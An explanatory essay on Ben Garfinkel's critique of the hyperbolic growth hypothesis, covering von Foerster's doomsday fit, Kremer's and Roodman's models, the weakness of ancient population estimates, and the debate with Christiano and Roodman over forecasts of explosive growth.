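# Ben Garfinkel's "Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?" and forecasts of explosive growth

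## The claim that growth speeds up as the world economy gets larger, 1960 to June 2020

In September 2020 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher then at the University of Oxford, posted a long document called *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He asked whether the history of economic growth gives any reason to expect far faster growth in the coming centuries. He concluded that it mostly does not, because the data from before the Industrial Revolution are too poor to show that growth had been speeding up all along. The data therefore lend little support to a forecast that growth will speed up again.

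Garfinkel tested what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that from the start of farming until the 20th century, the growth rate of the world economy tended to rise in proportion to the economy's size. Growth here means growth in total output rather than output per person, and is usually measured using gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. Extrapolating the hypothesised trend gives infinite output early in the 21st century. Nobody in the dispute expects that literally, but many people who worry about the long-run future took the trend as evidence that growth would accelerate again, with AI as the likely cause.

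### The growth equation

Write y for the size of the economy (or the population) and g for its growth rate. The models that follow all build on one equation:

g = s·y^B

Here s is a constant that sets the pace, and the exponent B measures how strongly the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. If B is 0, the growth rate is s at every size. This is exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same amount of time. If B is above 0, growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. Garfinkel's hypothesis, read strictly, implies that B is 1. The best-known estimate of B for GWP is 0.55. The table compares three economies that all start at 1% growth a year.

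| B | Growth rate after output doubles | Growth rate after output rises tenfold | Length of the first three doublings | Time until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 69, 69 and 69 years | never |
| 0.55 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 58, 39 and 27 years | 182 years |
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 50, 25 and 12.5 years | 100 years |

The last column takes a few lines of calculus. Differentiating the growth equation gives dg/dt = B·s·y^(B−1)·dy/dt. Since dy/dt is just g·y, this simplifies to

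dg/dt = B·g²

The rate of change of 1/g is −(dg/dt)/g², which equals −B. So 1/g falls by B each year and reaches zero after 1/(B·g) years. At that date, the singularity, both g and y are infinite. An economy growing at 1% a year has 1/g = 100, so with B = 1 it reaches the singularity in 100 years. Any B above zero gives a finite date, and a smaller B gives a later one.

### Doomsday in 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, were the first to fit this kind of curve to human history. They worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, and their subject was population. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete with one another, so crowding slows their growth. People can talk, the three reasoned, and can therefore band together against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time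 of Christ and 1958, and a least-squares fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (years left)^0.99

where the years left run down to the date 2026.87. The exponent 0.99 is 1/B, which makes B about 1.01. The data points lay within roughly 7% of the curve. The authors added that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

The fraction 0.87 falls in the middle of November, and the authors picked Friday the 13th. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that this was von Foerster's birthday and the exact day was a joke. The fit had an error of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected limits to hold the population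 down. The closing pages of the 1960 paper partly support this, as the authors call for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would roughly halve the birth rate. But they were serious about the trend, and wrote that technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations and would very probably do so for three more.

The date has now passed. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), using United Nations projections, puts the world's population at 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026, growing at 0.83% a year. The table in INED's *All countries* agrees. The 1960 formula gives about 480 billion for the same day. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

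Population growth peaked in 1963 at just over 2% a year, according to Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. That was only three years after the paper came out. Yet the formula kept matching the total population until the 1990s, as Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. The totals therefore still fit the forecast fairly well for three decades after the growth rate began to fall. The formula gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, when there were about 5.3 billion, and 6.9 billion for 2000, when there were 6.1 billion. For 2019 it gives 23 billion, when there were 7.6 billion.

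### Kremer's account of people and ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer extended the population series back a million years and gave a three-step economic explanation for the curve.

If everyone has the same small chance of making a useful discovery, twice as many people make twice as many discoveries. One farmer's use of a better plough design doesn't stop other farmers from using it, so each discovery can benefit the whole population. The growth rate of the level of technology, A, is q·P, where P is population and q is a constant.

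Ideas raise output. Land is fixed, so extra workers add less and less, and output is A·P^α with α below 1.

In the Malthusian part of the model, extra output leads to more people, so income per person stays near subsistence. Income per person is A·P^(α−1), so for it to stay constant, population P must grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology A. With α = 2/3, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people.

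Combining these relationships gives a population growth rate of q·P/(1−α), which is the growth equation with B = 1. Growth can stay hyperbolic even if discoveries get harder as technology advances. If the growth rate of A is q·P·A^(−β), with β above 0, the same substitution gives B = 1 − (1−α)·β. With α = 2/3, growth stays hyperbolic as long as β is below 3.

To test the model, Kremer regressed the population growth rate between successive estimates on the population at the start of each interval. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman reports the results as a B of 1.03 in one regression and 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, when the series stops in 1960. Both are close to the value the theory predicts, but they rely on ancient population figures that Garfinkel later came to distrust.

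Kremer's third link also explains why the 1960 forecast failed. Once countries grow rich, people have fewer children, a change called the demographic transition. Worldwide, births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, roughly the halving that von Foerster wanted. Extra output now mostly makes people richer instead of more numerous, so the feedback from output to population to ideas no longer operates. It is less clear whether feedback has ended for total output, because a rich society can still turn its output into research, machines and education.

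### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman was working for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) when he published a technical paper and a plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, in June 2020. He wanted to forecast growth from the statistics of past cases (an outside view) and compare the result with the usual forecast from the particulars of the present case (an inside view). On the inside view, population growth would fade, poor countries would finish catching up, and world growth would settle at 2.5% a year or less. Roodman drew on Kremer and on the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2000 had described the same history as a sequence of exponential growth modes.

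Roodman's series begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, an estimate of bare subsistence, for a GWP of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. The population figures up to 1400 come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Most of the incomes come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who gave estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and for more frequent dates after that. Between those early dates, Roodman assumed that income moved in step with population. His income per person stays between $400 and $551 up to 1400, so changes in GWP over that period almost entirely reflect changes in population.

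Earlier authors had mostly fitted a smooth growth law and tacked the errors on afterwards. In a hyperbolic process this loses something, because shocks carry forward. With B = 0.55, a plague that halved the economy would also cut its later growth rate by about a third, and an early invention of the wheel would have the opposite effect for centuries. Roodman therefore put the randomness inside the growth process, with the kind of calculus that financial economists use to price options:

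dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The first term in the bracket is the growth equation multiplied through by Y. The second allows for steady depreciation when δ is negative. The last adds a random change dW at every instant, scaled by σ. Roodman chose the form of this last term because it makes the equation exactly solvable, and he concedes that it may misstate how random history was. The method can also handle a series whose first two points are 5,000 years apart and whose last two are nine years apart. He also hoped it would make an infinite economy only a possibility, rather than a certainty as it is under the smooth curve.

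The preferred fit gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from the GWP of 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the probability that output never explodes is about 10^−69. That tiny probability is a fact about the equation, and it assumes the equation holds for the future as well as the past.

A rough hand calculation gives a date close to 2047. With the fitted values (s = 0.000147, B = 0.552, GWP = 73,640 billion dollars), the growth equation gives a growth rate of 7.1% for 2019. The time left is then 1/(0.552 × 0.071), or about 25 years, which points to the mid-2040s. But the world economy in Roodman's table grew by only 2.9% that year. With that rate, the same formula gives about 62 years, or roughly 2081. The model infers growth from the size of the economy and does not separately account for recent growth. Tom Davidson,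 a colleague at Open Philanthropy, later corrected these dates because of this weakness.

Roodman's choice of sample also changes the date. His preferred fit uses one observation per decade after 1950, because yearly fluctuations around a trend can lower the estimate of B. With annual data, B falls to 0.43 and the median year moves to 2073. Extending the decade-by-decade series back a million years gives 0.63 and 2041. Errors in the ancient figures seem to matter less, at least if they all run in the same direction. When he deflated or inflated the oldest GWP values by a factor of about 2.7, tapering the change to 1% for the most recent, the median year ranged only from 2043 to 2050. This test is a weak check on errors that differ from one date to the next, which could create or hide an acceleration between two ancient dates.

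Roodman posted the technical paper on the preprint server arXiv on 9 May 2026, still dated 15 June 2020 but with a rewritten abstract. The 2020 abstract opens with questions about pandemics, recessions and the agricultural and industrial revolutions, while the arXiv abstract opens with the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on outside views. The main estimates (the median year, its margin and the 10^−69 figure) match those in the 2020 blog post, and the data still end in 2019.

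### What Roodman made of the infinity

Roodman argues that the exercise is more than curve-fitting, because ordinary growth theory produces the same shape once technology is treated as an input whose stock rises with output. His example starts with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (people's skills) and technology, which together yield one unit of output. Suppose that reinvestment doubles every stock in a generation. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. Reinvestment is also four times as large, so each stock rises from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. Robert Solow's standard model avoids this acceleration by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates that output cannot affect. On this account,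 steady growth is an assumption of the model, and Roodman thinks economists have no equally simple theory of why it should last.

He still does not believe in infinite output. He sees a singularity as a sign that a model has left the range where it works and that something it omits has begun to matter. He names three omissions. First, real innovations take time to spread, which rules out infinite output but not a stupendously large economy. Second, people change how much they save and invest when their circumstances change, whereas the model fixes those rates. Third, production uses up natural resources. When he added a depletable resource to a simulated economy, output shot up and then collapsed to almost nothing.

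So he treats the projection as a guide to direction. If the long pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion of some size, most plausibly through AI. He also reads the projection as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could plunge as well as spike. He says it is impossible to be sure whether the slower growth of recent decades is a pause or a permanent change.

### How the model fares against its own history

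Roodman also checked whether the great economic revolutions fit his curve. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated thousands of paths forward, and found the percentile at which the real figure fell among them. If the model were right, these percentiles would scatter evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern from one date to the next.

Gross world product (GWP) in 1820 falls at the 95th percentile of the range the model predicts from data up to 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile, even though the model was by then fitted to data that included the earlier surge. The four points since 1990 all fall at low percentiles, and in the technical paper Roodman dates the run of low values from 1960. In the preferred fit, a test for correlation between successive percentiles rejects independence (p = 0.007). Roodman concluded that 19th-century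 growth broke with the past and that the model is not flexible enough to accommodate an event as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution.

That is a considerable concession, because Roodman's statistical case for hyperbolic growth rests on a comparison with constant exponential growth, which fits the whole record much worse. He did not compare hyperbolic growth with the phase transition view, which holds that the Industrial Revolution changed how growth works rather than continuing an old trend. Garfinkel, who had written nearly all of his document before Roodman's report appeared, made that comparison his main one.

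## Garfinkel's case against a long-standing trend, September 2020

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* Garfinkel reports "very little empirical support" for the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, and judges that a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well. More generally, he thinks researchers are in a state of "significant ignorance" about growth rates before modern times, so he doesn't claim to have shown that early growth was exponential.

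Garfinkel does not rule out another acceleration in growth. The growth rate has jumped twice, with farming and with industry. In the discussion under the post, he suggested that someone fully convinced of the episodic view should therefore see a better than even chance of at least one more jump, depending on their starting assumptions.

### How a single jump looks hyperbolic

The hyperbolic account and the phase transition account both imply that growth was far faster in 1900 than in 3000 BC, so a test on the whole record cannot easily separate them. An invented example shows the problem. Suppose a population grows at 0.05% a year while it is small, then jumps once to 1.5% and stays there. Take one observation from each period, 0.05% at 200 million people and 1.5% at 2.5 billion. Under the growth equation, the ratio of the two rates equals the ratio of the two populations raised to the power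 B:

1.5 / 0.05 = (2,500 / 200)^B

So 30 = 12.5^B, and B = ln 30 / ln 12.5, or about 1.35. That is a steeper acceleration than Garfinkel's strict hypothesis requires, even though the growth rate doesn't rise within either period. Extrapolated from the second observation, the fitted curve reaches infinity in 1/(1.35 × 0.015), or about 50 years, while the invented population would keep growing at 1.5%.

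Garfinkel thinks people have read too much into the famous estimate of B near 1, because the series behind it runs through the Industrial Revolution. A large and lasting rise in growth is enough to produce a positive B. His own example has no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% afterwards, and a regression on it still gives a B significantly above zero. The hyperbolic and phase transition accounts differ over the earlier millennia, when only the hyperbolic one predicts a rising growth rate. The tests for those millennia use population as a stand-in for output.

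### Where the ancient numbers come from

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) puts the world's population at 4, 5, 7, 14, 27, 50 and 100 million at seven dates between 10,000 BC and 500 BC. Garfinkel tried to trace these figures, and as far as he could tell, the estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Kremer took the 4 million from the same atlas that Roodman later used, McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Its population graphs for individual countries begin in 400 BC, so McEvedy and Jones estimated the total for 10,000 BC indirectly. They started with *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, and guessed that a quarter of its range of 68 million square kilometres was habitable. Gorillas live at about one per square kilometre. Early humans ate meat as well as plants, and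 a given area can feed far fewer meat-eaters, so McEvedy and Jones divided the gorilla density by ten. That gives 17 million × 0.1, or 1.7 million people. Humans later roughly doubled their territory by spreading to the far north, the Americas and Australia, and the climate improved. From this, McEvedy and Jones estimated that there were about 4 million people by 10,000 BC.

The assumed density is not arbitrary, since it agrees with figures for Aboriginal Australians, but it is far from a count. McEvedy and Jones wrote that they hadn't just pulled figures out of the sky, and then added, "Well, not often." They thought their methods usually gave an answer "fairly certain within an order of magnitude". Testing whether growth accelerated requires much more precise figures. In the standard series, population rises from 170 million in AD 1 to 265 million in 1000, a growth rate of 0.044% a year.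 If the population in AD 1 was actually 250 million, the rate falls to 0.006%.

In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, a review of the atlas, the economic historian Guinnane (2021) found that McEvedy and Jones defended their figure for AD 1 partly because it fitted an "exponentially rising curve" better than a rival estimate did. They had set it 100 million below the accepted total for the year 1000, which gave the first millennium steady growth. Using that figure to test whether growth was exponential is circular, and the circularity may help Garfinkel's side. Guinnane also found that 35% of the countries in the atlas have an identical growth figure for the years 1 to 1000. He calls most of the country figures before 1500 "little more than guesses".

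For dates before 10,000 BC, Kremer used estimates that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960. Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, points out that Deevey assumed that people had occupied ever more land, at ever higher densities, for a million years. Population is the product of land area and density, so accelerating growth follows from these assumptions. Deevey later described his treatment as "not very professional".

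Dow and Reed (2008), in *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, make a related complaint about both Deevey and the atlas. If a researcher multiplies the inhabited area by the density of modern hunter-gatherers, the estimated population grows whenever people reach a new continent, even if nobody has invented anything. Dow and Reed would instead look for rising density within a fixed region as evidence of better technology. In the regional studies they reviewed, populations before farming often stayed flat for thousands of years or moved with the climate. This is a bigger problem for Kremer's million-year series than for the hypothesis Garfinkel tested, which only begins with farming.

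The published totals broadly agree, largely because their compilers borrowed from one another. DeLong (1998) plotted eight of the series together and warned that agreement did not mean they were correct, "just that they are the same". Newberry, in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, reviewed six datasets and described the approach behind all of them as "educated guess-work", with few if any properly independent. Even his preferred dataset, the widely used HYDE database, is essentially the atlas with better modern figures and some regional additions. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, took his population levels from Kremer. Newberry's review is not fully independent confirmation either, because he drew heavily on notes by Garfinkel and Roodman when he discussed methods.

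### The regressions on population

Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to the old population data anyway, starting in 10,000 BC and extending the sample one date at a time. B was not significantly above 0 until the sample reached about 1750, although it was significantly below 1. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval for B ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

Growth rates calculated from Kremer's population figures help to explain why the early data give such a weak result.

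| Period | Population at the start | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| 5000 to 1000 BC | 5 million | 0.06% |
| 1000 to 200 BC | 50 million | 0.14% |
| 200 BC to AD 1000 | 150 million | 0.05% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 265 million | 0.09% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 425 million | 0.18% |
| 1700 to 1800 | 610 million | 0.39% |

Growth speeds up until 200 BC, drops to about a third of its previous rate for 1,200 years even though there are more people, and then picks up again. This pattern could come from a hyperbolic trend with large shocks, or from a series of regional booms and collapses with no trend in the growth rate.

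The interval Garfinkel found for B is wide enough to include both a large acceleration and a large slowdown in growth. Between 10,000 BC and 1700, the population rose from 4 million to 610 million. If B were 0.5, growth would have become about 12 times faster. If B were −0.2, it would have slowed by more than 60%. The data up to 1700 therefore count against the strict hypothesis, with B = 1, much more clearly than against a gentler acceleration, a point Roodman later pressed.

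The result also depends on how much each observation counts. Some of the intervals last 50 years and one lasts 5,000, so giving the longer ones more weight makes sense. When Garfinkel did this, B became significantly positive for most end dates, though still below 1. But the change came mostly from one observation, the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC. In the data up to 1700, it covers 5,000 of the 11,700 years and so gets about 43% of the weight. Without it, B was again not significantly above zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

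His decision to drop this interval is debatable. The hyperbolic account predicts that a tiny population will grow very slowly, and this is the only interval in his sample where that happens. But the interval roughly covers the first move to farming, where the episodic view also predicts a jump. The estimated growth rate is very sensitive to the starting population. If 2 million people were alive in 10,000 BC instead of 4 million, the growth rate over the next 5,000 years would be four times as high.

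Garfinkel also fitted an exponential and a hyperbola with B fixed at 1, and compared their average squared errors. The exponential fitted better on data from 5000 BC to a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution. When he added the figure for 10,000 BC, the two curves fitted about equally badly.

Birchenall had reached a similar result 13 years earlier with a series that began a million years ago. He found no sign of hyperbolic growth when he ended the series in 1500, and the fitted trend put the population in 2000 below 1 billion. But when he ended it in 200 BC, he could not reject hyperbolic growth, and the fitted trend reached the modern population by about the year 1000. The results depend so much on the end date that it is hard to rely on either.

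Errors in the data can also bias the estimate of B. If the population figure for one date is too high, growth after that date will look too slow. A regression that uses population at the start of each interval, as Kremer's did, will then pair an overstated population with an understated growth rate, which pulls B down. A failure to find B above zero may therefore partly reflect bad measurement.

Garfinkel put little weight on the regressions for much the same reason. He considered many of the data points close to "armchair guesses" and said the results had not substantially changed his views. He had also used ordinary random errors rather than the more careful treatment of shocks that Roodman developed. When asked, in effect, what would count as confirmation, he said that with perfect data from 5000 BC to 1700 he would want an estimate of B not significantly below 0.5. His own interval, estimated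 with the 10,000 BC figure included, ends at about 0.5, so even by his standard these data come close to leaving the question open.

### Evidence from archaeology and genetics

Archaeologists can use radiocarbon dates to estimate early populations without the atlas. Living things absorb radioactive carbon-14, which decays at a known rate after they die, so laboratories can date old charcoal and bone. A larger population should leave more of both. Researchers collect the dates from a region, spread each one over its margin of error, and add them together. The total for each period roughly indicates how large the population was relative to other periods.

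Garfinkel looked at published graphs of this kind, including some for China. Most showed large, concentrated spurts of growth, which the researchers often attributed to the start of intensive farming in the region. The population then levelled off or declined in many of the graphs. Growth over the few thousand years around a spurt was typically about as fast as the usual estimates for AD 1 to 1500. This is a problem for the hyperbolic account, under which the much larger populations of the later period should have grown faster.

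The comparison is weak because it sets some of the fastest stretches of growth in particular regions against an average for the whole world. If regions had their spurts at different times, the world total could still have risen smoothly. Garfinkel did no statistical analysis of these data. He relied on the graphs and summary statistics in the papers because he found the population curves a pain to recreate from the underlying datasets. He gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon evidence was close to useless for choosing between the two accounts, and thought his other datasets probably were close to useless for this.

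The method has known biases. Old deposits decay or get destroyed, which makes early populations look too small and later growth too fast unless researchers correct for the loss. Archaeologists also dig some places much more thoroughly than others. Earth Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe* describes how one team removed duplicate dates from single sites to reduce this bias. Newberry adds that many things besides population affect how much people leave behind, and he considers the record too patchy to give world population totals over many millennia. Cemetery evidence from early farming Europe shows a similar rise in population growth, which gives the method some support there.

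In his post, Garfinkel promised a more rigorous analysis by Alex Lintz, who had worked with him on the project. Lintz completed it as a master's thesis and later shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum. Lintz found a few jumps, a lot of stagnation and no clear long-run pattern until the past few hundred years. China's population seemed to have stagnated for thousands of years after farming arrived. These results support Garfinkel's reading, but Lintz warned that he had rushed much of the thesis while ill and working part-time. He thought the main results held and the remaining errors were mostly minor.

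Garfinkel also made a mistake in how he used genetic studies. The studies estimated *effective population size*, the size of an idealised, randomly mating population with the same genetic diversity as the real one. He had hoped that its growth would be a reasonable guide to growth in the number of people, but a commenter pointed out that the two can move in opposite directions. If a tribe with better farming wipes out and replaces another, the total population may rise quickly while genetic diversity falls.

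Effective size also depends heavily on the generations when the population was smallest. When a population changes over the generations, geneticists average its size with the harmonic mean, which small values dominate. For nine generations of a million people and one of 10,000, the ordinary average is 901,000, but the harmonic mean is only about 92,000. Estimates for humans are often around 10,000, tiny compared with the number of people alive even in 10,000 BC. Garfinkel replied that the commenter was most likely right and that these datasets probably could not give meaningful insight into population growth. His case against the hyperbolic trend does not depend on them, but without them, the radiocarbon graphs are his main evidence from outside the old population tables.

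### Two doubts about Kremer's model

Kremer's model gives a reason to expect hyperbolic growth even where the data are poor, so Garfinkel also examined the model. He reported that it might no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one key parameter were estimated from more recent data.

He doesn't name the parameter in his summary. It is plausibly β, which measures how quickly discoveries get harder as technology advances. With α = 2/3, the model stops predicting hyperbolic growth once β reaches 3.

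That threshold depends on land's share of output, here set at one-third, which Kremer called a generous estimate. He also considered a version with capital in which land's share is only a tenth. In that version B is 1 − β/10, so growth stays hyperbolic until β reaches 10. If β is the parameter Garfinkel had in mind, new data on research would not be enough to settle the matter. Applying a figure from modern laboratories to Neolithic farmers would also be a stretch.

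Garfinkel also thought that Kremer's model probably overstates the role of invention in early growth, a view he based on what he called some shallow reading on the history of agriculture. His example was China between about 200 and 1800. Much of its growth seems to have come from new crops, first an early-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam, and later maize and other plants from the Americas. Farmers also terraced hillsides and drained marshes for rice paddies, and wider markets helped people use resources better.

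Clearing land raises the population without any new ideas. If farmers double the amount of equally good land, twice as many people can live at the same income with the same technology. In a model that holds land fixed, the larger population would imply a 26% improvement in technology (the cube root of 2, with α = 2/3). The growth would then wrongly appear to support the link between people and ideas.

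New crops are a less clear-cut case. Garfinkel treated the arrival of American plants in Europe and Asia as a somewhat fluke ecological event that obscures the normal pattern of growth after 1500. But he accepted that it could also count as a product of technological progress, since people needed ships to bring the plants across the Atlantic.

Kremer also offered evidence that doesn't depend on the shape of the world population series. He compared societies that had no contact and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change and population growth. Birchenall disputes the comparison because Eurasia had better plants and animals to domesticate as well as more people. He prefers to compare the Americas with sub-Saharan Africa, where geography was more similar. By his account, Africa had more people and faster population growth after farming began, yet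 the Americas had larger cities by 1500. But his comparison for the period before farming infers population from genetic diversity, so it has much the same problem as the evidence Garfinkel gave up.

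## The replies of Christiano and Roodman, and the case for a one-off change

Roodman and Paul Christiano, who had both read Garfinkel's drafts, replied to him at length in the comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had written that he expected growth to accelerate again. Both accepted that the ancient data are poor, but they disagreed with Garfinkel about what a forecaster should believe without those data. Roodman also thought Garfinkel had tested the wrong claim.

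### Which value of B matters

Garfinkel defined his hypothesis as a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, so that B is 1. Roodman objected that any B above 0 produces accelerating growth and a singularity. Evidence against B = 1 therefore does little to answer the question in Garfinkel's title. Roodman also noticed that Garfinkel sometimes switched to the broader definition, so a reader could mistake a case against one speed of acceleration for a case against acceleration in general.

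Garfinkel called this a completely valid criticism. He had started with B = 1 and only partly revised the document. He had kept the stricter version for the radiocarbon graphs because B = 0 and B = 1 are far enough apart that even crude graphs can provide some evidence about them.

His regressions look different under the broader definition. His interval for B with data up to 1700 includes 0, but its upper end of about 0.5 is within the range of roughly 0.45 to 0.65 around Roodman's estimate for GWP. So the early data do little to distinguish exponential growth from hyperbolic growth at Roodman's pace.

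Roodman also complained that Garfinkel never stated how far, and in what way, the data could depart from the hypothesis. If someone claims only that population equals some curve plus an error, any curve fits, even the Manhattan skyline, because the error can make up any difference. The claim becomes testable only with a rule for the errors, for example that they are independent from one date to the next. If an S-curve flattens in 1950 while population keeps climbing, every later error is positive, which is evidence against the curve. Garfinkel conceded this too, and only then offered his standard of a B not significantly below 0.5.

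Roodman thought that, before his own work, Kremer had come closest to a proper test, and that Garfinkel had dismissed Kremer's regressions too quickly. But those regressions also have trouble meeting the requirement that errors be independent. The Durbin–Watson statistic, a common check for correlation between successive errors, is near 2 when there is none. It is about 0.9 in the two regressions where Kremer estimated B at 1.03 and 1.22, and Kremer suspected a break in the series around 200 BC. Roodman's own model also failed its test for independence.

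### Simplicity and the historians

Christiano compared Roodman's model with a history made of three exponentials, one each for foraging, farming and industry. The three-exponential model has more parameters and can match more possible histories, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives the two models even odds, and the hyperbolic model comes in 10 distinguishable versions while the three-exponential model comes in 1,000. Each hyperbolic version then starts with a probability of 5%, and each three-exponential version with 0.05%. To end up equally probable, the best three-exponential version must make the data 100 times as probable as the best hyperbolic version does.

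Christiano also thought three exponentials fit growth since 1500, the period with the best data, terribly. He suspected that people took the idea seriously only because of a folk sense that farming and industry were sudden revolutions. He argued that Garfinkel could not rely on that kind of guesswork after rejecting it in the population tables.

Garfinkel called the point about guesswork fair. His sympathy for the idea of sudden change came largely from economic historians, who use more than estimates of world output but disagree about a great deal. He was not committed to neat exponentials, and thought the most likely non-hyperbolic possibility was messy growth in each era beneath a rough ceiling. A transition between two such eras could take a few centuries and follow almost any path, so the gradual speed-up after 1500 would not count against this view.

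Christiano replied that an account that allows for revolutions but makes no predictions about them is close to the claim that growth sometimes accelerates and may do so again soon. Garfinkel agreed that the richer stories imply more ignorance, but thought that ignorance might well be justified.

### The figures for AD 1 to 1500

On the data themselves, Christiano gave more ground. His evidence for acceleration before industry had been a comparison of two long periods. Suppose growth from year 0 to 1700 was fivefold. At the same rate, the 10,000 years before that would have brought growth of

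5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000-fold

If the population was in the low hundreds of millions in year 0 and had grown at the same rate before then as after, only about 10,000 people would have been alive in 10,000 BC. That is far too few, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period. But if the population only doubled between year 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives 2^(10,000/1,500), or about 100-fold growth, from a starting population of around 2 million. That is quite believable, so the calculation no longer supports an acceleration.

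Whether population growth sped up after AD 1 depends on an uncertain estimate of the population in that year. In Kremer's table, population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth increases from 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.061% after it. If the true figure for AD 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, growth instead slowed from 0.042% to 0.034% a year.

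Kremer had defended an early trend with a similar comparison. He put growth at less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then to AD 1, and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. No plausible error in the figure for AD 1 would eliminate the fiftyfold rise after 10,000 BC, but that rise coincides with the arrival of farming, when the episodic view also predicts a jump. The later doubling depends on the disputed AD 1 figure.

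Christiano provisionally accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 might be too noisy to use. He did not think this helped Garfinkel much, because discarding them also removes one of the main pieces of numerical evidence against steady acceleration. That leaves a clear speed-up over very long periods, another since 1500, and the forecaster's prior beliefs.

Christiano was also unpersuaded by the radiocarbon graphs. He had spent some time fitting curves to the output of random but continuous growth models, and the graphs looked to him much like single runs of those models. Two unrelated exponentials can fit such a run well even when the underlying process hasn't changed. Garfinkel answered that the archaeologists usually linked the spurts to the start of intensive farming. Christiano asked whether "intensive" was defined independently or just marked the point where the population took off,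 and Garfinkel wasn't sure.

### Years or doublings

Much of the disagreement is about whether to measure time in years or in doublings of output. Christiano expects accelerations to arrive at random, on a timescale set by the current growth rate, so each doubling has some chance of bringing one. A millennium of slow growth is then weak evidence, because the economy hardly changed in size. Another commenter pointed out that Garfinkel's regressions suit the assumption that an acceleration is equally likely in any year.

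Measuring the record in doublings of GWP rather than in years gives the modern period much more weight. GWP doubled roughly seven times in the 11,500 years before 1500 and more than eight times in the five centuries since, so the modern period accounts for about 4% of the years but over half of the doublings.

A rough sketch, which neither man made, shows the effect on a forecast. Count farming and industry as two jumps.

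- **By years:** two jumps in 12,000 years is one per 6,000. With 74 years left until 2100, the chance of another by then is about 1%.
- **By doublings:** in Roodman's series, GWP doubled 15.5 times between 10,000 BC and 2019. If it grows at 3% a year from now on, it doubles every 23 years, or 3.2 more times by 2100. The expected number of jumps is 3.2 × 2/15.5 = 0.41, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.41), or about 34%.

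Two events are a tiny sample. A standard 95% interval for the rate of jumps stretches the 34% from about 5% to nearly 80%.

One advantage of counting by doublings is that the result depends less on where the record begins. If the record starts two million years ago with 10,000 people, the chance by years falls below 0.01%, while the chance by doublings falls only to about 23%. But because GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019 alone, counting by doublings also gives great weight to recent decades, when growth did not accelerate. Christiano accepted that decades of stagnation should raise the probability of more stagnation.

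### The case for a phase transition

Garfinkel later added a comment explaining why he leaned towards a one-off change in how growth works. He had found no prominent economic historian who favoured the steady trend. Joel Mokyr, for example, argues that earlier inventions such as the water mill transformed an industry and then progress slowed, but that in 18th-century Britain practical and scientific knowledge began to advance each other. Robert Allen argues that high wages and cheap coal made it profitable for British firms to invent labour-saving machines, which raised wages further.

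Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion, described growth as a string of separate gains that each run out. Tractors raise farm output until every farm has one. Growth looks exponential when such gains come close together and stagnant when they are far apart. His description fits either account, since the two differ on why the gains began to come faster.

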